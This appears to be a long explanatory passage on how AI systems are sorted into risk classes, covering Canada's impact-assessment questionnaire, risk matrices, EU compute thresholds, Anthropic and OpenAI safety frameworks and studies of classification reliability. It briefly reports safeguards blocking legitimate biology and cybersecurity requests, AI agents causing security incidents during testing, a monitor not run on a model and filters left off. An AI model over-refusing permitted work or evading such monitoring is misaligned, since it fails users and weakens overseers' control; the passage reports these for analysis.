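The third review made larger changes. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report written for consultation, found that departments had published only five assessments. They attributed the low number partly to the pandemic and to the fact that the rules covered only systems developed or bought since April 2020, but they also thought that many departments might not know about the directive. Departments had published some of the five after the system was in use, which the rules did not clearly forbid. The directive, as amended in 2023, requires departments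 to publish the assessment before the system goes into production.

The staff also worried that departments were automating because automation was popular. By one government count, around 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI, with more than 300 projects under way. The questionnaire did not require departments to justify automating. Bitar and colleagues proposed asking which need the system would meet, whether the department had considered a manual process and what would happen if it did not deploy the system. These questions add expected benefits to an assessment that had dealt mostly with harm, and the last two could lead a team to decide against automating.

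The original directive also left out hiring, because it covered services to the public but not decisions about the government's own staff. News reports had revealed that automated tools were helping to shortlist candidates for executive jobs. The staff report cited Amazon's résumé software as a reason to extend the scope, and the third review did so. Before then, the questionnaire would not have applied to the ranking tool in the worked example.

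The fourth review, in 2024–25, aimed to improve compliance and better protect human rights and people with disabilities. One proposed question was whether any variable might be a proxy for a protected characteristic. A team that considered it carefully might notice that a model favours verbs more common on men's résumés. Other proposed questions were about people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, and about whether complaints, audits or media reports had already revealed harm in the existing service.

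The questionnaire has roughly doubled in length. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* had around 57 questions. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 85, and the current one has 106. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the scoring has changed too, so a score of 52% may not mean the same thing under different versions. It also warns that people can misread scores from such tools, especially when documentation is thin, and that this can itself create risk.

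The main reasons for these revisions were gaps in coverage, late publication, unclear wording and missing questions. A record of systems that caused harm despite being assigned a low level would be a better basis for changing the weights. Five published assessments could not provide one, so whether a question deserves three points or six remains a matter of judgement.

### Risk matrices and the reversal problem

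The Canadian questionnaire adds up points for many factors, while a risk matrix uses only the two in the AI Act's definition of risk, probability and severity. Users place each hazard on both scales and read its rating from a grid. The grid often has five steps on each scale and colours from green to red. Organisations use such grids in fields including workplace safety, construction and counter-terrorism.

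The smallest useful matrix has one cut on each scale. Let likelihood run from 0 to 1 and severity from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the worst loss under consideration), with both cuts at 0.5:

| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 0.5 or more** | Medium | High |
| **Likelihood below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

Suppose a team finds two hazards in a hiring tool. The tool might misread unusual CV layouts, with a likelihood of 0.51 and a severity of 0.51, or systematically mark down women, with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.95. Misreading layouts is rated high because both its scores are just above the cutoffs. Discrimination is rated medium because its likelihood is just below the cutoff.

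Expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by severity, gives the opposite order, with 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26 for the layouts and 0.49 × 0.95 = 0.47 for the discrimination. A team that started with the high ratings would address the smaller problem first. Extra caution about severe harms would not justify that order either, because the discrimination is also more severe.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. The small grid above shows why. Its ratings guarantee the right order only when one hazard is rated high and the other low, because every high-rated hazard has an expected loss of at least 0.25 and every low-rated one has less. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, one pair in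 eight meets this condition. All other pairs either share a rating or could be in the wrong order.

Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is common. For example, likelihood and severity might always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 then has an expected loss of 0.14 and gets a low rating, while one with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 has an expected loss of 0.09 and gets a medium rating. Every medium-rated hazard in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low-rated one, so a team would set better priorities by reversing the ratings.

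Adding cells makes the typical error smaller but does not remove it, because some hazards still fall just on either side of each cut. Cox also set out conditions for a matrix to agree roughly with expected loss. Under those conditions, every cell in the lowest likelihood row must get the lowest rating, however severe the harm, because the row includes likelihoods so close to zero that even a severe harm has a small expected loss. Many organisations would rather give rare catastrophes the highest rating. This is defensible, but they are then no longer ranking hazards by expected loss and should say what they are ranking them by instead.

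He also argues that severity is hard to rate when a hazard could have several outcomes, so two careful people may give the same hazard opposite ratings. He adds that a rating contains nothing about the cost or effect of a remedy, so a manager cannot tell from it where money would prevent the most harm. For example, a cheap fix for a medium risk may be a better use of money than an expensive fix for a high risk.

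### Matrices as aids to discussion

One can accept all of Cox's arithmetic and still defend matrices. Before launch, nobody knows whether a likelihood is 0.49 or 0.51, and the realistic alternative to a matrix is often an unstructured meeting. Rating likelihood and severity separately stops people from treating a terrible outcome as a probable one. It also reveals disagreements. If an engineer thinks a hiring tool is unlikely to discriminate and a recruiter thinks it is likely to, they have found something to test, whatever rating the matrix gives.

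This is a good defence of using matrices in meetings and of the Canadian questionnaire, which may prompt a team to think about proxies or appeals whatever its weights are. The defence is much weaker when duties depend on the result. A group can treat 0.49 and 0.51 as the same in a discussion, but the difference matters when a rule requires a human decision at 51% and not at 50%. People whose project is near the threshold then have a reason to argue about the rating instead of the hazard. They can reduce this problem by recording their estimates and reasons next to each rating, so that whoever sets the priorities sees 0.49 and 0.95 as well as the word "medium".

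## Classes set by capability: general-purpose models before release

Officials can describe a hiring tool on a questionnaire because it has one use, but people use the same large language model to draft letters, write software, tutor children and rank job applicants. Sorting such a model by intended purpose would put it in every class or in none, so legislators and developers sort general-purpose models by what they might be able to do. They estimate this from the amount of computation used in training, which a developer knows before training starts, and from the finished model's results on tests of dangerous abilities.

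### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act has a separate class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication). The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

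A developer can estimate the total from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or fragment of text) the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would need 1.08 × 10²⁵ and be over. The developer can also estimate the total from the chips used. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, they cross the threshold in about 29 days.

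Developers decide these numbers when they reserve chips and money, so they can know the class before they have a model to test. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

The provider can contest the presumption in its notification by arguing that its model is an exception, with particular characteristics that mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects this argument, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results, the size of the training data and the number of business users. The provider of such a model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

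Providers can still release a model in this class, but they must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with these laws. In it, OpenAI notes that its own scheme for severe risks does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

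### Why compute predicts harm imperfectly

More computation has generally produced more capable models, but the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a hypothetical year in which developers triple both their computation and the benefit they get from each operation. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. Over time, a fixed threshold would therefore miss more models as capable as those it was meant to cover. As developers use more computation, it would also catch more models that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission may change the threshold, but it has to do so repeatedly to keep up with these changes.

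Training compute also doesn't account for the conditions under which a model is used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Both forms have the same training compute, but a malicious user could do different things with each.

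Compute is more useful for deciding which models to test and when. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts better methods, or after six months of other improvements. The company had earlier tried to keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the point where models become dangerous, but dropped it because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

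### A biology threshold, from threat to safeguard

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits such company frameworks with laying a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Version 3.4, the ninth edition, has been in force since July 2026 and covers biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research.

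Anthropic sets one capability threshold for models that could help amateurs make known weapons and a higher one for models that could help well-funded teams invent new weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new weapons. Under the policy, this means that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

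Anthropic's staff use a collection of tests and other evidence to make the case for whether a model has reached a threshold. The company dropped prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. For its regular risk reports, internal experts draft the assessment, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. As in a Canadian department, the people who judge the risk work for the organisation that wants to use the system.

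At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass them, regular attempts to defeat them, and security against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. It recommends further measures for the whole industry, including safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, but will not commit to these on its own.

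This loosens the link between class and duty. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy was to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The company now argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace of development. It still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

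Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the biology tests and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had taken to rule out CB-2. Anthropic nevertheless released it with the expanded biological safeguards already used for Fable 5 and 5.1. In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

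Assigning a model the right class did not guarantee that its safeguards were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors probably pose less danger than the general public, but anyone who checked only the model's class during those months would have missed the lapse.

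### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model reaches the lower biology threshold if it would significantly help amateurs do something difficult. Written tests measure only whether the model knows the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) examined how far that knowledge translates into practical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks either with help from mid-2025 language models or with only the internet.

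The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was whether participants completed a core set of tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on that outcome. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

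These models already did well on written biology tests, so a class based on those scores alone would probably have overstated how much they helped amateurs in mid-2025. A novice also needs steady hands and the ability to notice when a sample has gone wrong, which a correct written answer doesn't provide. Written tests are better at ruling out a danger, because a model that can't answer questions about a procedure is unlikely to be able to teach it, provided the testers have drawn out the model's best performance. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out that performance.

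Defenders of the thresholds have two good replies. First, models have improved since the trial, which ran in the summer of 2025 and had its results published in February 2026. Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026. Second, a laboratory trial takes longer than the gap between one model and the next, so it cannot classify a new model before release. Repeated trials could still show how much real help a model with a given score on written tests tends to provide, which would make those quicker tests easier to interpret.

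The second reply is that developers set these thresholds as a precaution. When Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards, in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, but it had not established that it had. If the safeguards were unnecessary, they inconvenienced some legitimate biologists, which is far less harm than a missed danger could have caused. The trial also provides little evidence about the higher threshold, which concerns trained, well-funded teams.

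Precaution has drawbacks too. Anthropic accepted more blocked cybersecurity requests for Opus 5.5 while it worked to reduce false positives. Putting every new model in a high class protects against missed dangers, but the class then no longer helps anyone decide which model needs the most attention. In *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg report, Coulton (2025) described the company as already assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk.

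### How OpenAI draws the lines

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower biology threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices in making known threats |
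| Higher biology threshold | Replaces scarce specialists for a well-funded team | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself |
| Cybersecurity | No threshold in this policy | High and Critical |
| Top threshold for AI research | Progress at twice the earlier rate, or a substitute for all research staff | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or a superhuman research agent |
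| Safeguards | Depend on the threat, with an argument about the remaining risk | Before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the lower biology threshold in similar terms, but they could still classify the same model differently. If a model were outstanding at breaking into computers but ordinary at everything else, OpenAI could put it in its highest class. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for such a model, although the company tests for these abilities and applies safeguards. A model that tripled the speed of AI research would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speedup.

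OpenAI has placed only one model, Astra, in its highest risk class, Critical. In August 2026 it concluded that the unreleased model might be Critical for cybersecurity and paused work on it before confirming the class, which is roughly how a precautionary threshold is meant to work. By 1 September it had run more tests, and it reported in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold: with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This classification required stronger safeguards.

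A committee of OpenAI's board can also hold back a release. The campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, that it had twice formally requested model delays.

By August, OpenAI had decided the framework no longer suited its models. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it and that most of the text dated from December 2023. Anthropic has revised its policy more often. It made four updates between April and July 2026, three of which changed the wording of a capability threshold. Frequent revision keeps a scheme current, but it lets a company move a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic publishes each change with its reasons, so outsiders can at least see when this might have happened.

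### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the hardest of these to apply, because it concerns the pace of progress as a whole. The company counts the threshold as met if AI replaces its research staff, or if two conditions hold. First, the company must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

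Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because each year's gains multiply. If models' effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, two years' progress in one year means 81-fold growth. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, since they may still have to wait for chips or experiments.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. In August, its public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that tests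 advanced models, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The class was meant to give early warning, so a model could belong in it and still be safe for now.

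The review was part of a larger, 11-week METR investigation, which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. This range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below two, so the dispute over 1.97 resembles the argument over 0.49 and 0.51 in a risk matrix.

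Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Four days later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In September, it had still reported no sustained doubling due to AI in the Opus 5.5 system card.

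The word "expect" made this an early classification, because a policy that required an observed doubling would have let Anthropic wait until the change had demonstrably happened. But outsiders can hardly check what a company expects. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a sensible worry if faster progress is itself the danger.

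The date matters because once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any risk report whose public version omits important evidence. If Anthropic had judged that its July models crossed the threshold, that rule could have applied to the August report. METR reviewed the relevant section anyway, but by arrangement rather than because the rule required it. Judging whether a model has crossed the threshold is unlikely to get easier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update of 20 November, that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

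### Models in use before release

Advanced AI models can pose risks before release because developers use them internally first, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers face. Staff may let a model write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Product law usually treats risk as beginning at market launch, which can be too late for these models, and some are never released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes one that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had no plans to release it, so a scheme that classified models only at launch would not have covered it.

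In 2026, AI agents caused security incidents while developers were still testing them. Constantin reports that in one case, OpenAI had a monitoring system but was not running it on the model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made such monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which increases computation by about 20%.

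Testing before internal use also misses some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. A small internal trial can therefore improve the classification, provided the model can do little damage during it.

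OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the main safeguard is keeping the model in a closed environment. Before staff may use the model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended, and it monitors the model closely once they do. For release, the company adds protection against misuse by large numbers of outsiders. The risk changes with the stage, since a model that is safe in a closed environment may not be safe with access to the company's code.

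OpenAI would start even earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will develop into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that AI models are harder to analyse with the same rigour.

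Anthropic's policy also covers models that only its staff use. If the company determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, so they would not start if it underestimated the model's risks.

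## Whether different people put the same system in the same class

A system's risk class should not depend on who assigns it. If one assessor puts a hiring tool in the high class and another puts it in the low class, the applicants' protection depends on which assessor the company asked. Reliability is how often different people reach the same result when they apply the same rules to the same system. It is a weaker standard than accuracy, since two people can agree and both be wrong. But when they disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the rules do not settle the case.

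### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of systems that two assessors put in the same class. It can mislead when most systems belong in one class. In this invented example, two pairs of assessors each sort 100 systems:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say high-risk | 0 | 45 |
| Only the first says high-risk | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says high-risk | 5 | 5 |
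| Both say low-risk | 90 | 45 |
| **Percentage agreement** | **90%** | **90%** |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| **Kappa** | **−0.05** | **0.80** |

The assessors in pair A never agree on a single high-risk system. Their 90% agreement comes entirely from systems that neither of them flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept to their usual proportions of high-risk and low-risk labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Each assessor in pair A labels 5% of systems high-risk, so by chance they would agree on "high-risk" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of systems and on "low-risk" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, a total of 90.5%. Their kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905)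 = −0.05. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups and to incomplete data.

Percentage agreement and alpha also diverge in real data. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, tested software that turns the AI Act into requirements for a particular system. Five AI ethics experts rated 37 of these requirements for correctness. Pairs of experts agreed 91% of the time on whether a requirement was good or poor, but alpha was −0.13. Almost every score was high, so the ratings hardly distinguished one requirement from another. A low alpha can therefore reflect too little variety in the sample rather than disagreement among the assessors. A reliability study should include both easy and hard systems and report both measures.

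### Tests in which several people classified the same systems

The five experts also classified the risk of two open-source systems themselves. All five put a résumé-ranking tool in the high-risk class. They disagreed about a program that outlines organs in medical scans and also predicts body statistics. Three called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers had picked this program because the fact that decides its class is open to dispute, so the split is weak evidence of how often experts disagree in general. But the experts had already seen the software's answer, "high-risk", which probably brought their answers closer together.

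The most direct test is in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background. Each participant classified four short case descriptions using only extracts from the draft Act, and four more with a decision tree of 20 questions. The researchers rotated the cases so that each appeared equally often with and without the tree. Four of the eight cases were obvious, such as a spam filter, and four came from the literature on difficult cases.

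| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Alpha, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Alpha, hard cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Average time per case | 95.5 seconds | 103.1 seconds |

Each percentage is based on 32 answers, so the gain in accuracy is only two answers, from 21 correct without the tree to 23 with it. All the alphas are far below 0.67, the lowest value that Krippendorff accepts even for tentative conclusions. Without the tree, people with some expertise in AI got about a third of the *obvious* cases wrong.

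Participants disagreed about how to classify a system that recognises patients' emotions. Nearly half thought it would not significantly breach anyone's rights and put it in the limited-risk class. The others saw both a possible breach and a benefit to patients, and classed it as high-risk. On the hard cases, participants disagreed about whether a device that plays a sound to keep tired truck drivers going violates human dignity or helps the driver, and whether repeat offenders are a "vulnerable group".

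The tree may have caused some of this. Its first question was whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values, which is close to asking participants to classify the system before they have looked at the facts. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify everything as prohibited. A tree that began with the Act's lists of uses might have worked better. Participants also had only a sentence or so about each system, and the final Act differs from the draft. The figures therefore suggest that short descriptions and abstract questions can make classification unreliable, but they do not give an error rate for today's law.

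### Three German counts

Other researchers have classified large collections of systems to count how many fall into each class. The best-known counts come from appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, and its non-profit, the appliedAI Institute for Europe. The appliedAI Initiative's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) covered 106 systems for ordinary business functions such as purchasing and marketing. The institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) combined those 106 with 535 from the University of Kaiserslautern. The institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, finished in 2026, covered 628 startups.

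| | 2023 study | 2024 database | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | 106 business systems | 641 use cases | 628 startups, each by its highest-risk use |
| Legal text | Drafts | Drafts | Final Act, without the Article 6(3) exemption |
| High-risk | 18% | About 3 in 10 | 25.4% of the 559 classifiable |
| Unclear | 40% | About 1 in 10 | 69 startups (11%) |

One of the remaining systems in the 2023 study might be prohibited, and the rest were low-risk (42%). Of the 559 startups, 48.3% were low-risk and 26.3% had only transparency duties.

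The first two columns of the table do not show that doubtful cases became rarer as people learned the rules. If the 42 unclear cases from 2023 stayed unclear, they make up about two-thirds of the unclear cases in the 2024 database, and at most about 4% of the added Kaiserslautern cases were unclear. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) supplied those added cases by classifying AI products and projects from a public German list with experts in computer science and law. It also found that it was often unclear whether a provision applied. Its systems may have been easier to classify, or its team may have been readier to settle on an answer. Both teams would have to classify the same systems to find out which.

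The institute's startup figures cannot show that the European Commission was wrong to estimate in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The institute concludes that this estimate does not hold for German AI startups, but it counted companies rather than applications, and one high-risk use was enough to put a whole company in the high class. The 628 startups had 2,451 use cases, or about four each. If every use case had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, a startup with four of them would have a 1 − 0.93⁴ = 25% chance of having at least one. So the institute's 25.4% is compatible with a share of use cases well inside the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher than 7%, because one company's products tend to resemble each other.

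The mix of systems matters at least as much. In the 2023 study, nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, but at most one of the 14 for marketing and sales was. A list with more hiring tools would have produced a higher total. Startups in health care and transport raised the 2026 figure in the same way. None of the three samples is representative of AI in Germany or the EU.

The results also depend on how unclear systems are classified. The high-risk share in the 2023 study could be from 18% to 58%, depending on where those systems belong. The range for the startups is narrower, from 23% to 34% of all 628. All three counts leave out the Article 6(3) exemption, which would lower the high-risk share.

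### The same function in different settings

One startup in the 2026 study sells software that predicts how lithium-ion batteries will perform and age. The institute could not classify the software. It is probably low-risk if it only tells an owner when to buy a new battery, but it could be high-risk, even with the same model and data, if it performs a safety function in a power grid or in a product that needs an outside safety assessment.

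Predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to forecast when a machine will break down, raises the same problem. The institute considers it lower-risk for factory machinery but thinks it may be high-risk for wind turbines, which can count as critical infrastructure. The 2023 study adds that maintenance software often runs outside the machine it monitors, so it is unclear whether the software is a *component* of anything. It is also unclear whether software with a safety-critical task still counts as a safety component if a backup system would prevent harm when the software fails.

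These cases are unclear for different reasons. Sometimes the assessor lacks a fact that exists. The institute took its descriptions from company websites, and could not tell from one of them whether a motion-capture system was able to identify people. Asking the company might have settled that. In other cases, such as the backup system, the facts are known but people disagree about the law, and only guidance or a court can help. In a third group, the company has not yet decided who will use the product, so neither a lawyer nor a more detailed questionnaire can provide the answer. This is the most common of the three problems in early classification.

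Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built a web tool that leads users through the final Act's classification rules. They watched 11 employees of an industrial company with more than 100,000 staff use it on AI projects from their own work. The employees were more confident when a system had a clear purpose, function and setting. Those whose systems were still in development, or could do many different things, often struggled.

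A team in this position can still classify each plausible use separately and write down what would change the class. For the battery software, the note might read "low-risk for replacement planning, possibly high-risk if it controls charging in a grid". The sales department would then know which customers to mention to the lawyers, whereas with a single label nobody would notice the question until somebody sold the software to a grid operator.

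### What confused practitioners

Some of the employees whom Schnitzer and colleagues watched also could not tell whether their software was an "AI system". The European Commission published guidelines on that definition in February 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. The term "safety component" was even harder to apply, because the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition can apply it to the AI Act and get the wrong class without noticing.

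The question about prohibited practices also misled several people into considering how somebody might misuse their system, when the question concerned its intended use.

Another 67 employees then used the tool on their own while it logged their clicks. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the one about product safety law. To answer it, a user has to know whether any of 20 EU laws covers the product, and whether that law requires an outside assessment. Few engineers know this, and it seems unreasonable to expect them to.

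Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and difficulty, but not accuracy. The employees brought their own projects, and no independent panel had determined the right class for each one. The researchers noticed several misclassifications but did not report an error rate. Most participants in the second group thought that the tool's support features helped them, but this does not show that they classified their systems correctly. The example of the two safety definitions shows how people can be confident in a wrong classification.

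### Automated classifiers

For the 2026 startup study, the institute had five large language models classify each use case and took the majority answer, choosing the lower class in a tie. Two human reviewers then checked the results. This table compares the machine's class with the final one:

| Final class | Machine said high-risk | Machine said transparency duties | Machine said low-risk | Total |
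|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| **Total** | **197** | **142** | **220** | **559** |

The machine matched the final class in 501 of 559 cases (89.6%). Kappa, calculated from the table, is 0.84, so the agreement is not just a result of most startups being low-risk. The machine identified all 142 high-risk cases (100% sensitivity). It also labeled 55 of the other 417 cases (13%) high-risk, so 28% of its 197 high-risk labels were wrong.

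These figures depend on how the two reviewers worked. They saw the machine's label first, and if both accepted it, it became the final class. They changed it only after a discussion. People tend to accept a plausible answer they have already been shown, so the machine's labels influenced the final classes used to test it.

I expect this to affect the perfect sensitivity most. That figure only means that the reviewers never moved a startup up into the high-risk class. Suppose ten of the 362 startups the machine placed lower were really high-risk and the reviewers missed them too. The true sensitivity would be 142 out of 152, or 93%, but the table would look the same. The test also excludes the 69 startups that nobody could classify, which were presumably the hardest. The institute says it wanted an exploratory map, not regulatory certainty, and the method was reasonable for that purpose. A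 test of accuracy would need reviewers who did not know the machine's answer.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 339 scenarios, each meant to belong to a particular risk class. A small model then classified them with the help of relevant articles from the Act. Its F1 scores were 0.87 for prohibited systems, 0.85 for high-risk, 0.65 for limited-risk and 0.45 for minimal-risk. F1 combines the share of a class's scenarios that the model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right. The model recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios and put the others in higher classes.

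Some of that caution may come from the instructions, which told the model to consider privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties. Almost any system, even a spam filter, raises at least one of these concerns. The answer key is also unreliable, since no legal experts had validated it. One scenario written as high-risk, a system that manipulates social media to influence voters, could well be prohibited. Stronger models would likely match the answer key more often, but that would not make the key more reliable. Many scenarios are also probably clearer than a real company's product description, because the writer was told which class to aim for.

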